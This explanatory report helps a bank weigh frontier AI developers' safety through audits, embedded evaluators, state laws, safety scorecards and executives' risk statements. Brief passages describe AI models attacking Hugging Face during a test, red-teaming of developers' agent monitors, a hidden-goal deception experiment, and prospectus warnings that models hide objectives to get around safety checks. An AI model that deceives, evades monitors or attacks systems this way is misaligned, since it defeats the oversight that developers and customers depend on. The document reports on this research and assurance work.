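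Brundage and colleagues consider METR's first review one of the earliest frontier AI audits and place it at the lowest of four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels measure how confident an auditor can be, so a developer could get a very bad result at a high level. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates, and the dates are its January 2026 forecasts.

| Level | Time and cost | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible |
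|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents and key staff | Intentional concealment, other models, gaps between documents and practice | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
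| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

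At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for anything they cannot test through the model. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and could confirm that a developer followed its own release rules for a particular model. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which the bank could learn whether a safety framework governs what the developer does. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as verifying an agreement between the US and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

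According to the paper, the best practice at the time was AAL-1. It recommends that level as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of its authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if buyers or governments adopted the proposal.

Some later work has examined more than individual models. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking parts of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both efforts found new vulnerabilities. The developers deserve some credit for allowing this work.

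### Assurance for a single system

Even a perfect audit of a developer would not show whether the bank's own assistant works properly, because that also depends on how the bank sets it up. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a process for assessing one AI system at a time, which they call assurance. They reserve "audit" for checks on a system's results, usually after launch. Assurance starts earlier, also covers how people built the system, and is meant to improve it.

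The assessor first identifies the people responsible for the system, from the leaders who approved it to its users, along with those it affects. A chart shows who should be involved at each stage. The assessor then interviews these people using a set list of questions and collects data, code and documents. The assessor rates each stage on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process and once for the outcome. The final report recommends improvements and gives an overall grade. The lowest grade means the assessor did not get enough access to judge, so an organisation cannot do well by withholding information.

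The researchers tried the process on two tools. One labelled business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, for which they interviewed seven people. At the firm, they learned that managers had pushed for the project partly to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. A user at the housing agency wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out.

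These findings are useful, but the trial tested only part of the method. The researchers did not collect data on how well either model performed, so they could not properly test the ratings for outcomes. They also interviewed six experts, who were mostly positive after a ten-minute presentation. One expert thought the process suited general-purpose AI less well, and a company lawyer could not imagine any past employer "subjecting themselves to third-party assurance". The accounting firm PwC helped sponsor the research, and accounting firms could profit from selling such assessments. The bank could use the process on its assistant but would learn little about a developer's frontier safety.

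### Who pays the auditor

An auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to please that company. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing, where competition for clients led to "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis, and where the auditors of Enron and Wirecard missed or tolerated fraud before both companies collapsed. Frontier AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money, so even an evaluator funded entirely by charity could soften a report to be allowed to test the next model.

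The paper suggests several other sources of funding, including insurers, business customers in high-stakes sectors, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. It does not recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best, but it proposes barring developers from paying for audits at AAL-3 and above. Customers could afford to pay. If 1,000 large companies shared the cost of a $1 million audit, each would owe $1,000, much less than the bank will spend on its own review. But every customer would benefit from the results whether or not it contributed, so each would be tempted to let the others pay.

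### The pledges to host embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work at a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy it would pay directly and had run a joint business group with since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

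Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, comes much closer to the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic expects evaluators to hold no shares in the company and take no funding from it. That condition is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's payments to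 Accenture.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. It said they would see some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms differ widely:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developer.
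- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's own proposal.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

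This falls short of OpenAI's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments,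 which is what a buyer reading its framework most needs to know.

Auditors will need more staff and time as well as more access. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They admitted in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. (Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI.)

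### What the law requires

The pledges are voluntary, and so is the main European rule on outside testing. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model goes on the market, if they can find qualified assessors. In return, signatories are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to Brundage and colleagues. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when the paper appeared.

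California's SB 53 was the first US law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws require developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Buyers will therefore get more documents, and developers will have to keep producing them. But developers will still write these documents themselves, and neither law requires an outside audit.

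Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require an audit. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The law covers any such developer whose models are available in Illinois. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, that means effectively every major developer in the world. The Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws, so the bank can't be certain that the audits will happen.

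The audits have limits. They test whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass. The developer also hires the auditor, so the conflict of interest remains. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. By the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a single AAL-2 audit could cost a developer as much as the fines for skipping one, although a public penalty would also embarrass the developer in front of customers.

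The law sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The first results will come too late for the bank's current purchase, but its lawyers could add a right to see the auditor's full report to the contract and schedule the renewal for after the report arrives.

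## What public safety scorecards measure

Until the Illinois audits arrive, the bank can consult a scorecard, a published comparison that grades several developers on the same safety indicators. Scorecards are free and quick to read, and they cover frontier safety, which the standard questionnaires mostly leave out. But a grade may be a panel's opinion of what developers have chosen to publish rather than a measurement.

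### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers. The institute has a stake in how people see these companies because it also campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports it.

The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, came out in July. The institute mainly chose companies with the most capable models on Arena, a public leaderboard, and included at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff collected evidence up to June 3 from system cards, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent the companies a survey in April. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

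The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers how developers test their current models for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders take part.
- Current harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers how well the published policies identify, measure, reduce and govern risk.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, monitoring of models inside the company, safety research and support for outside researchers.
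- Governance and accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers technical details, voluntary commitments, incident reports, public warnings and lobbying.

The seven reviewers who graded the evidence include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points). Reviewers decided how much each factor counted within a domain, so one could base a governance grade mostly on whistleblowing and another on legal structure. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

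| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
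| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall letter grades appear to be rounded down. Anthropic is 0.04 points short of a B-, and OpenAI is 0.02 points short of the C+ it received in the previous edition. The text of the institute's report doesn't match its table on two grades. The text still gives OpenAI a C+, and it lists the highest existential-safety grade as C-, while the table lists it as D+.

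The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so a bank can't tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that some gave a B and others a D.

### The reasons behind the grades

The reviewers graded against absolute standards, so a D+ can be the best mark in the industry. According to the Future of Life Institute, they found that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for existential risk. Those companies scored highest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because detecting a problem does not prevent it. Another thought alignment was also inadequate as a main strategy, since some of the worst harms so far came from models that were too eager to please their users.

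In risk assessment, no company had tested the flagship model under review in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether a model makes people better at causing harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company, and the index recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. In July, about a month after the cut-off for evidence, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The attack came from a cybersecurity test rather than ordinary internal use, so the recommendation only partly applies. But a bank that had read it would have been better prepared than one that saw only OpenAI's C+.

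The current harms domain, which includes privacy and safety benchmarks, is the closest to the bank's concerns. Reviewers also considered reports that people had used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of minors, lawsuits linking chatbots to suicides, and Anthropic's military work. A bank that cares mostly about its customers' files would have to look up the privacy indicator itself, and it would find no indicator for whether the service stays available.

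The grades are also becoming out of date. The reviewers looked at Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both companies have since released newer models. The reviewers received their evidence six days before Anthropic launched Fable 5, so they could not consider the model's recall.

### Rating the frameworks line by line

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies only on what they wrote in their safety frameworks, leaving out system cards and research. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in managing AI risk. They published the paper in December 2025 and revised it in 2026.

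Each score runs from 0%, when a framework does not mention the subject, to 100%. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring, and two others checked it. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores with quotations from the frameworks, so a buyer can check a score against the quoted passages and disagree with the score.

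The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Identification covers which risks a company looks for. Analysis covers how much risk it will accept and what would trigger action. Treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and governance covers who decides and who checks.

| Developer | Overall | Governance (25%) | Treatment (25%) | Analysis (25%) | Identification (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
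| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
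| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies therefore score low partly because they choose not to adopt practices that others already use, although the researchers think some methods, such as ways of measuring risk, may not exist yet.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on how much weight each group of scores gets. OpenAI scores higher on identification and analysis, while Anthropic is well ahead on governance. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other three groups shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first.

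The paper also rates a framework that Anthropic has since replaced. The old version earned 50% for its policy on pausing development, a criterion worth 3.25% of the total. The new version drops the unilateral pause commitment. If that cut the criterion's score to zero and nothing else changed, Anthropic's total would fall by about 1.6 points, which would probably put OpenAI first. The new version might gain points elsewhere, so its actual score could be higher or lower.

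Five companies appear in both ratings. The two orderings agree on nine of the ten pairs, the exception being Meta and Google DeepMind, which are one point apart in the framework paper. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta describes threats in more detail, while Google DeepMind's wording leaves more to its discretion. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. The paper discloses this, but a buyer considering G42 should give that result less weight.

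The ratings differ most visibly on xAI. Stelling and colleagues gave it 58% for risk culture, close to Anthropic's 63%, because xAI promises in its framework to protect whistleblowers and mentions surveying employees. The institute's reviewers looked beyond the framework and gave xAI an F for governance, and the institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. A company can do quite well in the framework rating with promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the system card that people had expected based on its framework.

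The Future of Life Institute lists several other ratings, but most are older:

- SaferAI's ratings website, which it last updated in July 2026, is the most current.
- AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, rates how companies work to prevent catastrophes. He last updated it in September 2025, along with a companion site that examines developers' safety claims.
- Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures openness. The index cites editions from October 2023 and May 2024.
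- HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM test models directly, so they can help the bank compare products but reveal little about how a developer handles catastrophic risk.

Stelling and colleagues rated Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but they report that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. If the bank's shortlist included both companies, which one looked safer would depend on the scorecard the bank chose.

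### Safety, disclosure or agreement

A good grade could mean that a developer is safe, that it discloses a lot, or that it agrees with the people grading it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and finds it hard to distinguish a developer that does little about safety from one that says little about it. It could not assess how much developers spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely publish this. It also warns that it may undervalue a company's safety culture by focusing on documents, and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments.

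Disclosure is useful to a buyer. Of the nine developers, only Anthropic publishes both a detailed account of how its models should behave and its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The bank could compare its assistant's behaviour with the published account. But a developer could improve its grade by publishing more without making its models safer.

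One indicator gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey. The institute runs the survey to fill gaps in the public record, and the answers can be unflattering. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that it has no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although California law already requires such reports. A bank would want to know that, but rewarding the act of replying is harder to justify, since a company could answer every regulator and customer fully and still decline to help a campaign group.

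The institute also checks whether companies have endorsed its October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. It argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint, especially if its leaders sign. This indicator plainly measures agreement with the institute's own position. A developer might oppose a ban because it doubts that governments could enforce one, and still run careful tests. The indicator did little to help the top-ranked companies. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' executives had. Peng Zhang of Z.ai was the only chief executive among the nine companies to sign, and Z.ai still received an F for existential safety.

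A third indicator covers lobbying. To earn an A for information sharing, a company must advocate for stronger safety and accountability standards, while one whose messaging "actively undermines safety regulation" gets an F. The institute reasons that developers have the expertise to advise governments, and that their record shows which of them want to raise standards. This record is useful evidence of sincerity, because customers have reason to doubt a company that promises them caution but lobbies against rules requiring it. The indicator can also penalize honest disagreement about a particular bill. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that it would hinder innovation, but endorsed the Illinois audit law in 2026. Anthropic supported the Illinois law and gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

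Companies also get credit when their leaders warn the public about catastrophic risk. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, calls such warnings a distraction and says large companies use them to win rules that would lock out smaller competitors. If he were right, the indicator would reward self-interest, though Mistral is one of those competitors and so has its own stake in the argument. Mistral's last place does not depend on his opinions, since the company also has no published framework and did poorly on safety benchmarks.

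The reviewers have strong views. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it apparently did not look for people who think existential risk is exaggerated.

These choices probably have little effect on the ranking. If reviewers gave the ten information-sharing indicators equal weight, each would count for one sixtieth of the overall score. Moving from the lowest mark to the highest on one of them would add about 0.07 points, while Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. Both companies answered the survey and neither company's leadership signed the statement, so lobbying is the only one of these three indicators on which they could differ. Removing the domain would leave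 every developer in the same place, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might swap. The survey may have a larger indirect effect, because reviewers also used the answers as evidence in other domains. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the edition whose survey it did not answer, but the reviewers had several other complaints about it.

It is much harder to establish whether higher grades go with fewer disasters. Stelling and colleagues only assume that better frameworks reduce risk, and did not assess whether the processes a framework describes are any good. Incident counts would be a poor test, because a low-graded developer that has reported no escaped models may have had none or may not have looked for any.

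### How much weight a grade would need

Suppose the bank puts the index into a weighted score. It gives safety posture a weight *w* and everything else, such as performance and price, the remaining weight of 1 − *w*. The safer developer leads by *s* points on posture and trails by *r* points on everything else. Its advantage is worth *w* × *s*, and its disadvantage costs (1 − *w*) × *r*. The safer developer wins only if the first is larger, which means that

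*w* > *r* / (*r* + *s*).

To use the formula, the bank has to put both parts on the same scale. On a 100-point scale, Anthropic's 2.66 out of 4.3 becomes 61.9 and OpenAI's 2.28 becomes 53.0, so Anthropic's lead, *s*, is 8.8 points. If Anthropic trails by six points on everything else, a figure invented for this example, posture has to count for about 40% of the total before it changes the result. Against xAI, which scores 15.1, Anthropic's lead is 46.7 points, so with the same six-point deficit a weight of about 11% is enough.

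| Anthropic compared with | Lead on posture | Weight needed if it trails by 6 | Weight needed if it trails by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.8 | 40% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 15.1 | 28% | 12% |
| Meta | 31.2 | 16% | 6% |
| xAI | 46.7 | 11% | 4% |

A bank that gave frontier safety five points out of 50 would be weighting it at 10%. With a six-point disadvantage elsewhere, that weight would not change any of these results. With a two-point disadvantage, which is plausible if the leading models are roughly equivalent, it would decide the comparisons with Meta and xAI but not those with OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

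The answer also depends on which scorecard the bank uses. Anthropic leads OpenAI by only one point in the framework paper, so posture would need a weight of about 86% to overcome a six-point disadvantage, compared with 25% against xAI.

The bank's method of rescaling matters just as much. Purchasing teams sometimes give the best bidder 100 and the worst zero. If the bank did this with the index scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would grow from 8.8 points to 58.5. The weight needed to overcome the same six-point disadvantage would fall from 40% to about 9%, even though neither company's safety would have changed. A buyer should therefore choose the scale before it sees the scores, so that no one can pick a scale to favour a particular bidder.

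### Where the bank can use a scorecard

The index is most useful for separating groups of developers. Google DeepMind and Meta are 0.69 points apart, a gap that small disagreements among the reviewers would not close. Each of the top three developers has a higher grade in every domain than any of the other six. A purchasing team could reasonably ask a low-graded developer for more evidence before considering it, especially if it has published no framework.

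The index is much less useful for choosing among the bank's three candidates. Anthropic leads OpenAI by about one step on the grading scale, such as from C+ to B-, and nobody outside the institute can tell how much the reviewers disagreed. On existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI have the same grade, and Google DeepMind is one step behind. One reviewer warned that companies were "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when they differed only marginally on the largest risks.

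A minimum grade would not help the bank choose either. Requiring a C overall would keep all three candidates and exclude the other six developers, while requiring a C for existential safety would exclude every developer.

There is little evidence on whether buyers use these grades. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies deploying AI could use their ratings to understand the operational and legal risks they might inherit. The Future of Life Institute lists newspapers and magazines that covered earlier editions of its index. Neither is evidence that anyone has chosen a supplier by its grade.

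The bank may get more from the comments than from the grades, because it can turn the comments into questions for each developer. It could ask OpenAI whether its executives can still overrule its Safety Advisory Group, Google DeepMind who can stop a release without executives' approval, and Anthropic why its danger thresholds aren't expressed in numbers. The framework paper is useful in negotiation because it identifies commitments that another company has already made. If a developer calls an annual outside audit of its framework impractical, the bank can point out that G42 has promised one.

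## How developers present existential risk to customers and investors

The bank's directors have probably heard about AI and extinction from the developers themselves, in interviews, essays and, since October 2026, a stock market filing. A developer's risk narrative is its public account of how dangerous AI is and why people should trust the developer to build it anyway. Developers differ in how serious they make the danger sound and in what they ask others to do about it.

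### Four accounts of the danger

Anthropic says that the danger is grave and that a careful developer should therefore be among the leaders. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised as a warning of civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly and well. Amodei wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether its institutions are mature enough to use it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

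Anyone who believes this has a strong reason not to build such systems. In its defence, Anthropic argues that other companies will build them anyway, that researchers need powerful models to study how powerful models go wrong, and that a company with a large market share can influence its rivals. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described an example of such safety research in 2023. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was working on a version of its model Claude with an open goal, such as answering helpfully, and a hidden one, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. A much weaker model might be unable to deceive anyone, so testing it the same way would reveal little.

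The first part of the defence is the most doubtful. Every developer that joins the race because others are racing gives them another reason to continue, and any company can consider itself the careful one. Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI and said they left to build a company that put safety first.

OpenAI has traditionally treated existential risk as real but manageable if developers release AI in stages. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), it argued that gradual release gives people and institutions time to adapt. This reasoning makes sense for harms that first appear in small, visible forms, but it is less reassuring if a model hides its capabilities or a single mistake could kill everyone.

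Google DeepMind and Microsoft hold roughly the same view. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that the company would build very capable systems with limits that keep people in control.

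According to a third account, independent checks and a company's own caution are enough, and the industry does not need to slow down. Meta comes closest to this position. Arthur Mensch of Mistral gives the fourth account, that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The argument about slowing down became much more public in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed, writing that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimates the chance of that within the decade at more than 10%, and Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to The State of AI.

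OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in a post that same week that developers need more powerful AI to make later AI safe, but that racing towards models that build their own improved successors is risky. He favoured both voluntary steps to slow development and binding rules on every company, according to Fortune (2026). This position is much more cautious than a promise to release products gradually.

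On September 12 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each developer, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, while Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In that case Meta was checking itself, which is weaker than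 an independent check.

| Developer | Account of the danger | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Grave, so a careful developer should lead | Amodei's essays |
| xAI | Grave, at least according to Musk | Musk's reply to Amodei |
| OpenAI | Real; release in stages and slow down together | Pachocki's post, Altman's reply |
| Google DeepMind | Real and manageable | Hassabis's signature in 2023 |
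| Microsoft | Real; build within limits | Suleyman's essay, Scott's signature |
| Meta | No industry-wide slowdown needed | Zuckerberg's remarks |
| Mistral | Exaggerated | Mensch's remarks |

The table records what leaders said, and a buyer could easily read too much into it. Musk's reply didn't commit xAI to anything, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had given xAI an F for existential safety two months earlier. Anthropic and Meta are closer in practice than their statements suggest. Anthropic will not slow down alone, according to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, so for now it, like Meta, is relying on checks without a slowdown.

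### What each audience hears

A bank negotiating with a sales team hears very little of this.

| Audience | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Humanity may not be ready for the power AI gives it | Self-improving AI is risky, and developers should slow down |
| Investors | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", alongside an "age of miracles" | No public prospectus yet |
| Business customers | Data controls, with encryption keys that customers hold | Zero data retention for eligible customers |

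The phrase "age of miracles" comes from the video that Anthropic showed investors before selling its shares. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), Amodei said humanity could solve problems "that have eluded us for millennia" and that the company had to manage the risks carefully while running a viable business.

Developers leave existential risk out of their material for customers and cover security and privacy instead. Anthropic's trust centre offers security reports and certificates. OpenAI says on its enterprise privacy page that it does not train on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic also excludes business customers from its training terms. Sales teams prepare answers to the questions on buyers' forms, so the omission does not necessarily mean that either company is hiding anything. But a purchasing team that reads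 only a developer's sales material could finish its review without learning that the developer's chief executive thinks the technology might kill everyone.

Amodei has an argument that would connect the two messages. He told Fortune that companies want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, a developer can sell frontier safety without mentioning extinction, because customers who pay for reliability are already paying for safety.

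Amodei's argument is partly right, though it holds better for loss of control than for misuse. An assistant that stays within its permissions is better for the bank, and the same property would be very important in a much more powerful system. But controllability does not prevent misuse, because a model that follows instructions perfectly would also follow a criminal's. The developer therefore also needs refusals, monitoring and checks on users, which can get in a legitimate customer's way. The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day data retention was a conflict of this kind.

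Developers may give governments yet another account of existential risk. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, claims that its head of policy talks about alignment in public but differs little from OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk in meetings with officials. Samin offered no record of such meetings and told employees to ask for themselves. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a related charge that Anthropic cultivated a reputation for supporting oversight while opposing rules such as penalties before any harm occurs. Anthropic's support for the Illinois audit law is evidence against the broadest form of this charge, but not against Samin's claim about private meetings.

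### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering on October 26, 2026. The company can be held legally liable for misleading statements in the prospectus, whereas its chief executive, Dario Amodei, can revise his essays at any time.

Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse it, replicate it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with too much autonomy. It acknowledged that this concern exists even "within our organization", according to Nolan. In another passage, Anthropic described a risk to "society" that depends on whether people develop and deploy AI responsibly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic said it could give no assurance that its efforts to reduce such risks would succeed.

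Some of Anthropic's more specific warnings affect customers directly. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. If Claude misbehaved in that work, it could introduce flaws into Anthropic's systems or future models. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline". That would make system cards, which report those measurements, less useful to a bank that relies on them. Anthropic also doubted that any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The bank's lawyers should therefore ask what money would back a promise to compensate the bank for a very large loss.

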